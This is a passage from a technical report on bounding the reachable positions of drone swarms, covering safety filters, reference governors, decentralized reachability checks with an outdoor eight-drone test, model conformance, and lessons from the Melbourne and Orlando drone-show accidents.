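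The guarantee requires both drones in a pair to do their share of the braking. If an intruder disables the filter on one drone and accelerates it towards the other, the rate at which the pair can reduce their closing speed drops from $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ to $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$. For identical drones, this rate is zero until the hijacked drone reaches top speed.

### Filters that respect the motors' limits

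A filter can issue commands that the motors can't carry out if its safe region ignores their limits. For example, suppose the only rule is that drones must stay at least 5 metres apart. Two drones that are 10 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second still satisfy the rule, but to keep satisfying it they would have to brake at a combined 40 metres per second squared, four times their limit.

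The square-root formula avoids this for two drones flying straight at each other, but many machines have no such formula. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, use simulation instead. They start with a backup controller that respects the limits and a small region that the system never leaves while this controller is running. A state $x$ then counts as safe if

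$$\min\Big\{\, h_b(\phi(x,T)),\ \min_{0\le\tau\le T} h_s(\phi(x,\tau)) \Big\} \ge 0.$$

Here $\phi(x,\tau)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds under the backup controller, $h_s$ is non-negative in safe states, and $h_b$ is non-negative in the small region. Under the backup controller, the system must reach the small region within $T$ seconds without passing through an unsafe state. Every state that passes this test has at least one safe sequence of commands within the motors' limits.

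A barrier condition needs a slope, but the minimum in this formula has kinks where the slope is undefined, so Rabiee and Hoagg replace the minimum with a smooth function that is always slightly lower. The computer checks only a limited number of moments between 0 and $T$, so the safe region needs an extra margin to cover the time between them. As the quadratic program nears having no solution, their method gradually shifts control to the backup controller, so an admissible command is always available. They demonstrate the method in simulations of an inverted pendulum and a wheeled robot, using a model without disturbances.

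Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, include disturbances and test their supervisor in flight. A hovering quadcopter can't accelerate sideways until it has tilted, so an ordinary barrier condition on sideways distance may give the filter no useful command. Their supervisor instead computes a box containing every state that two quadcopters could reach under a backup controller, and changes the software's commands if necessary so that the box can still fit inside a known safe region within the next second. The backup controller acts like a spring and a damper, drawing the quadcopters to positions one metre apart both horizontally and vertically. If the optimisation finds no solution, the backup controller takes over.

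In the experiment, faulty software sent two 700-gram quadcopters to the same point, and the supervisor kept them on opposite sides of it. Most calculations took between 2.5 and 3 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. That would allow up to 250 updates per second, though the quadcopters flew with only 100.

The formal guarantee is much narrower than the flight suggests. It assumes disturbances of at most 0.0001 metres per second squared, but a 0.1-newton gust would accelerate a 700-gram quadcopter over a thousand times as much. Llanes and colleagues also determined the size of the safe region numerically. The method has to check every corner of the box. Two quadcopters confined to a vertical plane have eight state variables and 256 corners, but four in the same model would have 18 variables and over 260,000 corners.

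### Moving the target instead of overriding the motors

A reference governor leaves the drone's low-level controller in charge of the motors and changes only the target position it receives. If an operator orders a drone to a point 50 metres away, the governor moves an intermediate target $q$ towards that point, no faster than the drone can safely follow:

$$\dot q = \Delta\,\rho(q,r), \qquad \Delta = \kappa\,\big(\Gamma(q) - V(x,q)\big).$$

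The function $\rho$ gives a direction towards the final goal $r$ and away from obstacles, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the pace. $V$ measures how far the drone is from resting at $q$, similar to the energy in a stretched spring. While $q$ stays still, the low-level controller makes $V$ fall. $\Gamma$ is the highest value of $V$ at which the drone is guaranteed to stay within its limits. If $V$ rises to $\Gamma$, $\Delta$ becomes zero, the target stops, and the drone settles without breaking a limit.

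This takes so little computation that *Invariant Set Distributed Explicit Reference Governors for Provably Safe On-Board Control* (2021) reports running it 500 times a second on palm-sized, 35-gram quadcopters. Each quadcopter stays within a set distance of its own moving target, and the targets stay far enough apart to prevent collisions. Allowing a larger distance from the target lets the quadcopters fly faster but forces them to take longer detours around one another.

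The flights used groups of four, five and nine quadcopters. A person steered the group of four with a handheld wand, moving it abruptly to provoke a failure. The governor held back the targets whenever the motors came close to their limits. The group of nine formed a series of letters in the air. In simulations with randomly placed quadcopters and obstacles, the governor had no collisions in 500 runs per setting, while a similar method that moved the targets without checking $\Delta$ often did. The quadcopters relied on motion-capture cameras for their positions and on a ground computer to pass messages between them, so the inspector would have to trust both.

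### Deadlock and conflicting constraints

A supervisor can keep every drone safe and still prevent the group from doing its job. Suppose two drones are ordered to swap places and fly straight at each other. The filter picks the safe command closest to the one from each drone's software, which is to go forwards, so both slow down until they hover face to face. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of deadlock sometimes happens with their filter.

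The reference governor adds a small sideways push so that two drones in this position circle round each other. In simulations with many agents, the push made little difference overall, freeing some groups but trapping others. Deadlocks were rare except in very crowded spaces. A deadlocked drone is safe only while its battery lasts, so an operator still has to notice the problem and send new orders.

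A worse problem arises if no command satisfies all the constraints at once. Suppose three example drones are in a line, with neighbours 7.5 metres apart, and every pair must stay at least 5 metres apart. The middle drone is hovering, and the outer two are flying towards it at 7 metres per second. All three pairs pass the check, because the formula allows a closing speed of 7.07 metres per second between each outer drone and the middle one, and 14.1 between the outer two, which are closing at 14.

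Each outer drone needs 4.9 metres to stop on its own but has only 2.5. The pairwise condition assumes that the middle drone will back away from both, but moving away from one brings it closer to the other. Climbing or swerving doesn't create enough distance in time either, so the drones will break the 5-metre rule whatever they do. The theorem by Wang and colleagues guarantees that the robots stay safe if their commands satisfy every pairwise condition, but it doesn't guarantee that such commands exist. If the filter fails in a crowd, their barrier function pulls the robots back towards the safe region afterwards, which may be too late.

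An operator can avoid the conflict by requiring that each drone can stop by its own braking alone, as in the reserved circles described earlier. An outer drone approaching a hovering one at 7 metres per second would then have to start braking 9.9 metres away instead of 7.45.

### Learned planners that avoid collisions in tests

Engineers often train a planner by rewarding it for reaching a goal and penalising collisions. This lets a gain in speed offset a higher risk of collision. If saving a second earns 10 points and a collision loses 1,000, a shortcut that saves a second increases the expected score as long as it adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of a collision.

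Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*, add a filter after a learned planner. They train the planner on a single drone among obstacles, which is simpler than training a whole group together. A central quadratic program then changes the planner's commands as little as possible while keeping all the drones apart. They used this method to fly six small quadcopters through a crowded space. For drones that can accelerate in any direction, the program's separation constraints cover every moment between updates, but for other linear models they cover only sampled moments.

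Their proof of safety assumes that the quadratic program has a solution at every step. A solution always existed in their simulations, which looked two seconds ahead and updated the commands every 0.1 seconds. But they prove only that each constraint can be satisfied on its own, so the constraints could still conflict with each other, as in the three-drone example.

Some learned planners avoid nearly all collisions in tests but have no proof of safety. *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) builds on DeepReach to train a network that approximates the value function for pairs of robot arms. Each arm plans its own motion and treats the others as opponents. The table gives results from 100 simulated trials per task, with and without the learned safety constraint.

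| Task | Collisions without the constraint | Collisions with the constraint | All goals reached with the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving large objects, two leading arms | 32 | 0 | 85 |
| Carrying upright cups, two arms | 33 | 2 | 82 |
| Passing through a doorway, two arms | 91 | 1 | 71 |
| Carrying upright cups, three arms | not reported | 2 | 78 |
| Carrying upright cups, five arms | not reported | 4 | 57 |

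The learned constraint clearly makes these arms much safer, but the absence of collisions in one task doesn't show that collisions are impossible. If the true collision rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. With five arms, 39 trials ended without a collision but with at least one arm not having reached its goal. Chen and colleagues state that using neural networks gives up formal safety guarantees. An inspector could use results like these to choose between planners, but would still need a verified controller or a supervisor to rule out a collision.

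### The three envelopes on one drone

Suppose a drone is hovering in still air 60 metres from a crowd. Its position is known to within 1 metre and its velocity to within 1 metre per second. For simplicity, the comparison covers only motion directly towards or away from the crowd.

Under hardware limits alone, the drone could travel about 93 metres in ten seconds, so the inspector can't rule out that it reaches the crowd.

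For the closed-loop envelope, suppose the drone runs a verified controller that holds it at its hover point by commanding an acceleration of $-p-2v$. Its distance from that point is then at most $(1+2t)e^{-t}$ metres, a bound that peaks at 1.2 metres after half a second. The command never exceeds 3 metres per second squared, well within the motors' limit. This proof covers only hovering, so if the operator wants the drone to photograph a roof 30 metres away, the analyst has to verify another controller.

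For the enforced envelope, a supervisor lets the software fly the drone anywhere within 50 metres of the hover point, as long as the drone can always stop before that boundary. When the drone is at top speed, a supervisor that checks ten times a second has to start braking it 11 metres before the boundary, plus an allowance for measurement error.

| Envelope | Greatest distance in 10 s | Greatest distance in 60 s | Software it covers |
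| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 93 m | 593 m | Any |
| Closed-loop | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | One hovering controller |
| Enforced | 50 m | 50 m | Any, while the supervisor works |

The enforced envelope leaves the drone enough room to photograph the roof while keeping it away from the crowd. If the supervisor failed while the drone was hovering at the boundary, the drone could reach the crowd, 10 metres away, in two seconds.

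## Computing the bounds in flight: a field test with eight drones

A supervisor that keeps drones apart needs an up-to-date estimate of where each drone could go. One central computer could work this out for the whole fleet, but every drone would then depend on its link to that computer. In *Decentralized Real-Time Safety Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Tran, Nguyen and colleagues proposed that each drone compute a box around its possible future states, send it to the others, and compare the boxes it receives with its own. Phillips, Tran and Bradley later tested a version of this method outdoors on eight quadcopters in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*.

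### Growing a box one face at a time

The drones compute their boxes by face-lifting, a method that Dang and Maler published in 1998. A box that covers position and velocity in three dimensions has six ranges and therefore twelve faces. For each face $e$, the computer finds $\hat f_e$, the highest speed at which any state on that face moves outwards. It then moves the face out by

$$\Delta\,\hat f_e + \epsilon,$$

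where $\Delta$ is the length of the time step and $\epsilon$ is a small extra margin. If every state on a face moves inwards, the face stays where it is.

Suppose a drone starts from rest and accelerates at a steady 2 metres per second squared. After 4 seconds it is 16 metres away. If the computer covers those 4 seconds in one step, it has to use the highest speed, 8 metres per second, for the whole step, so the box extends 32 metres. With two steps the box extends 24 metres, and with four steps 20. Each halving of the step length halves the overestimate but doubles the computation.

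This makes face-lifting convenient for a small onboard computer that has to finish by a deadline. The program starts with one large step, which gives a loose box almost immediately, then keeps halving the step and repeating the calculation while time remains. Every completed pass gives a valid outer bound for the assumed motion, so the program can stop after any pass.

### Exchanging and checking boxes

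Each drone repeats the following routine.

1. It measures its position and velocity, adds margins for measurement error, and computes a box that covers the next $T$ seconds.
2. It broadcasts the box, along with the time at which the box was computed.
3. When a box arrives from another drone, it checks whether the box has expired.
4. If the box is still valid, it compares it with its own latest box. If the two overlap, a collision may be possible, and the drone brakes.

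The rule for expired messages has to allow for small differences between the drones' clocks. Let $t_j$ be the time at which drone $j$ computed its box, and let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the largest errors of the two clocks. Drone $i$ may use the box at time $t$ on its own clock only if

$$t < t_j + T - \delta_i - \delta_j.$$

With a horizon of 4 seconds, a box that takes 2.8 seconds to arrive is useful for only 1.2 more seconds. Clock errors of 3 milliseconds per drone shorten that by a negligible 6 milliseconds. *Robust Safety Assurance* leaves out these error terms because GPS keeps the drones' clocks synchronised. *Predicate Monitoring in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) also relies on a known limit on clock drift to detect when separate machines jointly break a rule.

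The extended version of the 2019 paper, *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a trial with eight simulated quadcopters and a 2-second horizon. Messages took 1 to 2.6 milliseconds on average, and the whole routine took less than 30 milliseconds of each 200-millisecond control period.

A drone can also respond to an overlap by changing its route. In *Decentralized Safe Control for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems using Real-time Reachability Analysis*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues use the overlap to work out how far each quadcopter can safely continue before it needs new waypoints. In their example, two quadcopters on the same patrol route approach each other. One has 1.4 seconds before it could enter the overlap and the other has 0.8, so both have time to stop at the next control update and turn back. The proof assumes that a quadcopter can always find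 a new route in time. The trial ran on a laptop, with three quadcopters and no lost messages.

### The outdoor test

Outdoor tests of this kind are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on robot swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. An earlier project, STARMAC, applied reachability analysis to four vehicles.

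The eight quadcopters each carried a flight controller, a GPS receiver, a Raspberry Pi 4 computer for the collision check, and a low-power XBee radio that formed a mesh network with the others. The first version of the program, written in Python, was too slow, so the researchers rewrote it in C++. Each drone computed a new box every half second with a horizon of 4 seconds. In simulation, these settings had left enough time to stop from the top speed of 10 metres per second.

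The drones all flew at the same height on a mission to track ground targets over an area of 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered every drone to fly to the same point in the air, as a faulty swarm controller might. A drone that found an overlap braked and hovered until the operator gave the all-clear.

The drones detected all 140 deliberate attempts to cause a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened, and no drones collided. The table gives the slowest time any of the eight drones recorded for each task in the two phases of the test.

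| Task | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute own box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Encode the message | 0.016 ms | 0.0076 ms |
| Broadcast | 970 ms | 2,772 ms |
| Decode one message | 0.13 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Check one pair of boxes | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |

The program was meant to spend at most 5 milliseconds on each box. In the first phase it took three times as long, because it started another pass whenever any time was left, even if the pass couldn't finish by the deadline. Each extra pass nearly doubles the total time. For the second phase, Phillips and colleagues added a formula to predict how long the next pass would take, which kept computation within about 0.3 milliseconds of the target. Broadcasting was far slower, with the longest delay on each drone ranging from 1.9 to 2.8 seconds in the second phase.

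Even with no misses in 140 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. They may not have been, since the paper also gives 140 as the total number of vehicle flights, including six flights by the full group of eight, and drones in the same flight share wind and radio conditions. If only the six group flights counted as separate trials, the miss rate could be as high as 39% at the same confidence level.

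### A box that follows the current motion

The program computes the boxes in this test from each drone's measured velocity and acceleration, not from its hardware limits. It assumes that the drone will carry on in much the same way, and adds margins of 1.5 metres for position and 1.5 metres per second for velocity, which Phillips and colleagues based on the largest GPS errors they expected. For a drone flying straight at a steady speed, the box therefore extends $1.5 + 1.5 \times 4 = 7.5$ metres to either side after 4 seconds. The example drone from earlier, with its limits applied to each axis separately, could move 30 metres sideways in that time.

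Suppose two drones hover 20 metres apart. Their boxes each extend 7.5 metres, leaving a 5-metre gap, so the check finds no possible collision in the next 4 seconds. But if faulty software makes both drones accelerate towards each other at 5 metres per second squared, they meet after 2 seconds. New boxes computed half a second after they start moving would overlap, because both drones have gained speed. If both brake at the same moment, they must do so within 1.4 seconds of starting to move to avoid a collision. Because the first check was wrong about the full 4 seconds, the drones' safety depends on a prompt second check and working brakes.

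The earlier method has a similar gap. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* presents a proof that the box contains every path the drone could take, but the proof covers only a drone that keeps its current command for the whole 2-second horizon, because the program computes the box from that command alone. The controller issues a new command every 0.2 seconds.

Face-lifting would work just as well with hardware limits. The computer would move each face at the highest speed that any permitted command could produce. However, the box for an example drone that is hovering would be at least 60 metres wide after 4 seconds, and two such boxes would take up nearly all of the 7,800 square metres available. Eight drones could fly there only because the test used the narrower motion model.

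An inspector could still treat the system as a kind of enforced envelope, with the collision check as the supervisor. But the check doesn't establish that the drones will be able to stop if they wait until the next check. Phillips and colleagues chose the horizon and checking period based on simulated flights, which are weaker evidence than a proof.

### When a message does not arrive

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the boxes that the others sent. Phillips and colleagues argue that the system can tolerate this because a drone gets several chances to receive a warning. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

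$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%.$$

This assumes the losses are independent. Radio messages are often lost in runs, for example while something blocks the signal. Suppose 40% of messages are still lost overall, but after one loss the next message is also lost 80% of the time. The chance of losing five in a row is then $0.4 \times 0.8^4$, or about 16%, and the chance that a warning gets through falls to 84%.

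The five messages also have to arrive in time. Four checking periods $T_v$ separate the first from the fifth, and the fifth then takes $\tau_b$ seconds to arrive, so

$$4T_v + \tau_b \le T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_v \le \frac{T-\tau_b}{4}.$$

The paper prints this last expression with a plus sign in front of $\tau_b$, but the preceding equation leads to a minus. The plus sign would make a slower radio seem to allow longer gaps between messages.

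With a typical delay of half a second, the drones have to send a box at least every 0.875 seconds, and they send one every 0.5 seconds, which is often enough. At the longest measured delay, the limit falls to about 0.3 seconds, so the fifth message could arrive too late. Even if the period exactly equals the limit, the last message arrives at the moment of the collision. An example drone needs 10 metres to stop from top speed, a distance it covers in one second at that speed, so the horizon has to include at least one more second for braking.

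A more basic weakness is that the check reports a possible collision only when a drone receives a box that overlaps its own. A drone that receives no boxes therefore keeps flying, even if a collision is possible.

Mayya's wheeled robots instead stop if they receive no message before their precomputed safe time runs out. Mayya developed this method for the Robotarium, a test facility at Georgia Tech where outside users control robots remotely and dropped messages kept interrupting their experiments. Because the safe time allows for anything a robot's neighbours could do, the proof still holds if several robots lose communication at once. The proof assumes that the central computer keeps robots apart while it can communicate with them, and that robots avoid any that have stopped.

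Mayya tested the method indoors on four robots patrolling a corridor at up to 0.3 metres per second. Motion-capture cameras measured their positions to within 5 millimetres, and the computer sent commands five times a second. The robots kept moving smoothly through short simulated communication failures, and this caused no collisions. The failures were random, but the conditions were otherwise much easier than those for drones outdoors.

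The drones could follow a similar rule and brake whenever the latest box from any neighbour expires, but with their radios they would stop often. Suppose every message that arrives takes 0.4 seconds. After receiving a box, a drone has seven more chances to receive a new one before the old one expires. The chance of losing all seven is 0.16% if losses are independent. But eight drones have 56 sender–receiver pairs, each carrying two messages a second, so some drone would brake unnecessarily about every nine seconds. The rule would be safer, but it would need a more reliable network to be practical.

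### The radio limits the fleet before the processor does

Phillips and colleagues estimate how many drones the onboard computer could handle. In each checking period, a drone computes and encodes one box, then decodes and checks one from every other drone, which gives

$$N \le \frac{T_v - \tau_{rs} - \tau_e}{\tau_d + \tau_c} + 1.$$

Here $\tau_{rs}$ is the time to compute the box, $\tau_e$ to encode it, $\tau_d$ to decode a message and $\tau_c$ to check a pair. The reported limit, based on the slowest times in the first phase, is 3,968 drones. Putting the printed times into the formula gives 3,409, and rounding in the printed figures is too small to explain the difference. The second-phase times give 633, because checking a pair of boxes took up to 0.71 milliseconds, about 60 times as long as in the first phase.

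Even the lower figure is far more than the radios could support. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the network, rather than computation, limits the size of the fleet. Eight drones each sending two boxes a second produced 16 messages a second, and the network already lost 40% of them. The inspector's twenty drones would send 40 a second, and 633 drones would send over 1,200. For very large swarms, Phillips and colleagues recommend giving each drone a fixed time slot to transmit, so that messages don't interfere with one another.

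This problem was hard to foresee from the earlier simulations. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* included message transfer in its own estimate and put the limit at 64 to 168 drones. But the average transfer took at most 2.6 milliseconds in that trial, compared with 300 to 600 milliseconds outdoors.

Airspace also limits the number of drones well before computing time does. At 10 metres per second, each drone's box is about 49 metres long and 15 metres wide. If all the drones stayed at one height, at most ten such boxes could fit over the test area without overlapping.

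Other methods for avoiding collisions differ widely in how much delay they tolerate. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) presents a controller for fast, agile drones that coped in simulation with delays of up to 50 milliseconds and as few as ten messages a second. The simulations included 100 flights of four drones for each combination of delay and message rate. In the outdoor test, the average radio delay was at least six times as long as 50 milliseconds, and each drone sent only two messages a second.

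*A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests much longer delays in simulations with 150 drones. When the delay rises from 1 second to 5, the success rate falls from about 96% to just above 92% in two of the three scenarios. In the third, where the drones have less time to react, it drops noticeably at long delays. These rates help compare methods, but an inspector can't use them to bound what the drones could do.

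When two drones fly straight at each other, the delay between measuring a drone's state and acting on the message that reports it adds to the time between checks in the earlier spacing formula. For the example drones, with checks every half second and a typical delay of 0.4 seconds, the gap has to be at least 38 metres. With the longest measured delay of 2.77 seconds, it rises to about 85 metres, and every lost message adds another 10 metres. The 5 milliseconds spent computing the box account for only 10 centimetres of the gap, so a processor twice as fast would let the drones fly 5 centimetres closer together.

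## What the bound assumes and how the assumptions fail

A reachable set is computed from a model, so if the model leaves out something the real drones can do, a drone can end up over the crowd even though the calculation is correct. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, divides a complete proof of safety into three levels: sensors and computers that run reliably, programs without coding errors, and algorithms whose answers are provably right. The thesis deals with the third level and assumes the other two.

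An inspector who relies on a hardware envelope accepts six premises:

1. The motion model covers everything the real machine can do.
2. Wind and other disturbances stay within their assumed bounds.
3. The starting positions and velocities are right to within the stated error.
4. The number of agents doesn't grow.
5. No outside machine or person adds to what the agents can do.
6. The limits stay as they were when the analyst measured them.

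Mathematics can't establish any of these, so someone has to check them against the real drones and the real site.

### Comparing the model with recordings

Engineers test the first premise by conformance checking. They record how the machine behaves, compare the recordings with the model's reachable set, and enlarge the model until that set contains every recording.

Suppose an analyst flies the example drone from rest at full power 99 times and measures how far it travels in one second. If the model assumes a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone should travel at most 2.5 metres. If it travels 2.7 metres on one flight, the model is wrong, and the analyst has to raise the acceleration limit to 5.4 metres per second squared so that the model covers all 99 flights.

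A model with several uncertain quantities could be enlarged in many ways, so a computer looks for the smallest enlargement that fits the data:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \text{size of the reachable sets} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k^{(m)} \in \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\alpha) \ \text{ for every test } m \text{ and time } k.$$

The list $\alpha$ gives how far each uncertain quantity may vary, $y_k^{(m)}$ is a measurement, and $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(\alpha)$ is the set of measurements the model allows at that moment. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* applies this method to a car brake on a test bench. The brake went through eight tests at different temperatures, some with a wet or corroded disc. The researchers used six of the tests to set the ranges of six uncertain quantities, and the resulting sets also contained the measurements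 from the two held-back tests.

The definition shows why this falls short of a proof. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety results carry over from a model to the real system if and only if the model's set contains the real system's set in every possible test. Nobody knows the real system's set, so measurements have to stand in for it. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) state in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that finite data can't certify the exact containment relation.

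Data can support a statement about probability instead. If $n$ tests fix the ranges of $d$ quantities, the expected chance that the model covers a new test is at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

An analyst might limit a single quantity, such as acceleration, to the highest value seen in 99 flights. If the next flight is of the same kind, each of the 100 flights is equally likely to have the highest acceleration, so the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the limit. Over 20 such new flights, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 20 in 119, or about 17%.

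The brake has six quantities to fit and only six tests, so the formula guarantees just 14% coverage. The paper acknowledges that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests. For a pendulum with five quantities to fit, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recordings guarantee at least 95% coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that an unlucky set of recordings makes this false. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. They also simulated a quadcopter that was 5% heavier than its model. The enlarged model, fitted to 100 flights, reproduced all of them and about 95% of new ones.

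These percentages assume that the tests and the later flights come from the same distribution. If engineers design the tests specially, the guarantee covers only further tests of that design, not ordinary operation. Hostile software is worse, because it can deliberately choose commands that nobody tested.

Test data tends to be thinnest at the limits, where it matters most for a hardware envelope. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) uses 33 minutes of recordings from a six-jointed robot arm, with a reading every 4 milliseconds. It treats each reading as the start of a new test, which gives 497,880 tests per joint, but most of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The recordings also exclude any movement that would make the arm hit itself or exceed its maximum motor currents. Excluding these movements is sensible with an expensive robot, but hostile software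 might command them.

The same paper reports that when a model was too simple, the program that designed a controller from it would often pick one that made the real arm unstable, partly because the tests hadn't produced the relevant motion. To fix this, the researchers run the new controller, record the arm again, refit the model, and repeat until the model matches the new recordings. The model of Kaffa's quadcopter, described earlier, had a related fault. It was fitted to gentler flying, and the real motors responded more than twice as fast as it predicted.

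For a hardware envelope, the analyst should fly the drone at full power in every direction, with a fresh battery and no payload, and add a margin to the most extreme result. The tests should resemble an attack more than normal use, but even then they can't show that the margin is large enough.

### When the wind exceeds its bound

In July 2023, 500 light-show drones took off beside Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the official Australian accident report, traces the loss to wind. The drones had a wind limit of 8 metres per second. The wind exceeded that limit shortly after launch and was more than twice the limit as the drones moved towards the show area.

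The operator's rules for keeping people away resembled the inspector's calculation. They set a distance for each flying height, based on the drones' top operating speed plus a tailwind at the limit of 8 metres per second. For a height of 122 metres, the distance was 70 metres. The show's highest point was 126 metres, and with a wind of 16 metres per second the ATSB puts the necessary distance at over 100 metres. This agrees with a rough check, since an object takes about 5 seconds to fall 126 metres if air resistance is ignored, and another 8 metres per second of wind would carry it about 40 metres farther in that time.

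The zone that night was only 47 to 54 metres wide, because a public jetty stood 62 metres from the edge of the show. So a correct wind forecast would have fixed the failed wind premise, but not the crew's failure to apply the result of the calculation.

Operators can check this premise by measuring the wind where the drones will fly. The Melbourne crew took readings at ground level with a handheld meter. Most were between 5.5 and 7 metres per second, but one was 15, and a crew member remarked that it was "only for a second". A worst-case bound has to cover short gusts too. The operator's wind plan included a better test, sending up a single drone first, but neither pilot knew it was part of the plan for the event.

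A fleet's control software can also detect during the flight that an assumption has failed. In Melbourne, the software estimated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speed, and showed 9.9 metres per second within 20 seconds of the launch command. The display had no alarm, and the pilots didn't know about it. The ATSB recommended adding an alarm.

An alarm helps only if a safe response is still available. When the pilot saw the errors mounting and ordered the drones to hold position, most of them accepted the command but couldn't carry it out. Flight logs from drones that had stayed out of the water show motors at full throttle and tilts of up to 53 degrees, and the manufacturer concluded that the motors could no longer provide enough lift. A supervisor that enforces an envelope by braking to a hover relies on the same wind bound as the envelope itself, so a strong enough wind can make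 both fail.

### Knowing where the drones are

Sensor error is the easiest part of the third premise to handle, because an analyst can enlarge the starting set to cover it. A closed-loop envelope must also account for continuing error in the measurements the controller uses. *Online Safety Verification of Trajectories for Unmanned Flight*, by Althoff, Althoff and Scherer, accounts for both effects and tests its method in simulated high-speed helicopter flights. A hardware envelope needs only the larger starting set, since it already covers every command, including any that a controller would give because of a bad reading.

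The bound also assumes that the drones and the crowd are correctly placed on the same map. In December 2024, a drone from a light show in Orlando, Florida, hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the operator later found that the show's position had been rotated by 7 degrees, which put the software's boundary fence too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres. The crew had also failed to send the drones the file with their final flight paths, and drones collided soon after take-off. The preliminary report doesn't establish how much each error contributed.

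An error like this does not depend on the accuracy of the satellite receiver. A crew can check for it by carrying one drone to a few landmarks, such as the corners of the audience area, and comparing the reported coordinates with the plan.

Someone can also falsify a position deliberately. In satellite spoofing, a transmitter drowns out the real navigation signals with false ones. Suppose a drone with a ten-second radius of 90 metres is 70 metres from a crowd, but false signals make it appear to be 120 metres away. The inspector would wrongly conclude that the drone could not reach the crowd within ten seconds.

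The Melbourne investigators ruled out spoofing after finding that the positions on the control computer matched footage from security cameras. This is a good check because the cameras don't depend on satellites.

Reachable sets can also expose false satellite positions. The example drone can move at most 2.5 metres in one second from a hover, so a reported jump of 50 metres in that time must be false. A patient attacker could evade this check by shifting the reported position one metre every second, which adds up to 60 metres in a minute. A bound that starts from a surveyed launch pad avoids this problem because it uses no satellite readings after take-off, but it keeps growing during the flight. A bound recomputed in flight stays small but carries over any error in the latest position.

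Position errors can also make an accident hard to investigate. At the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, 89 drones fell into Darling Harbour. Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* quotes a statement that blamed "compromised positional accuracy" and said no drone had left the safety boundary. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* thought the drones looked well outside their flying zones, and said one came down within metres of people he was with. A bystander may misjudge a boundary at night, but if the statement relied on the drones' own position records, it relied on the measurements it described as compromised. Independent camera or radar tracks would be better evidence than either account.

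### Extra agents and outside help

A bound for twenty drones doesn't cover a larger group. Forty drones could bring twice as much weight to a spot that all of them can reach. The bound still holds if drones are removed. The Orlando crew took two faulty drones out of a group of 500 before the launch, and any bound for 500 also covers 498.

An inspector can easily count drones standing in rows on the ground, but should also ask what else the operator owns. The company in Melbourne had 1,136 registered drones and the equipment to fly two separate groups of 500 or one of up to 1,024. An inspector who approved one group of 500 would need to know that the second was locked away or out of range.

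The assumption that the drones get no outside help is harder to check because help can take many forms. Someone could put a drone in a van and drive it 500 metres towards the crowd in a minute, which is nearly as far as the drone could fly in that time. They could also fit a fresh battery or hook two drones together, as researchers did with the s-bots described earlier.

The practical defence is to control access. The premise becomes believable if guards let nobody near the drones between the inspection and the end of the flight, and no other aircraft can approach. The inspector must then trust the guards, which is reasonable for a ten-minute show but much less so for a month of unattended operation.

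### Physical limits and firmware caps

The bound's last assumption is that the limits do not change. A physical limit comes from the machine's construction, such as the power its battery can deliver or the thrust of its propellers. A firmware cap is a number set in the low-level software that controls the motors. A data sheet may list either one as "maximum speed", but only a physical limit holds regardless of which program the machine runs.

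Suppose the example drone's top speed of 10 metres per second is a firmware cap, and its motors could drive it at 18. With the same acceleration limit, removing the cap increases its ten-second radius from 90 to 148 metres, which puts a crowd at 120 metres within reach. If the inspector is worried about an intruder replacing the software, the analysis should have used 18 metres per second from the start.

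To tell a physical thrust limit from one set in software, an engineer can disconnect the drone's flight controller, mount the drone on a test stand and run its motors directly from a full battery. Any software could command the thrust they produce in this test. An operator who wants a lower physical limit can, for example, add a fuse that cuts the power above a certain current or fit smaller propellers.

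Physical limits can change as well, but someone has to change them on each machine. An intruder fitting stronger batteries would have to reach the drones one at a time, and a seal on each battery case would show the tampering. A firmware update can reach the whole fleet by radio at once and leave no visible trace.

Caps also fail without an intruder. In Orlando, the operator had set the boundary fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which further reduced the rotated fence's margin. In Melbourne, the fence worked by sending a stray drone home and shutting off its motors if it stayed outside. This can't stop a drone that the wind is carrying, and with its motors off, it falls wherever its speed and the wind take it.

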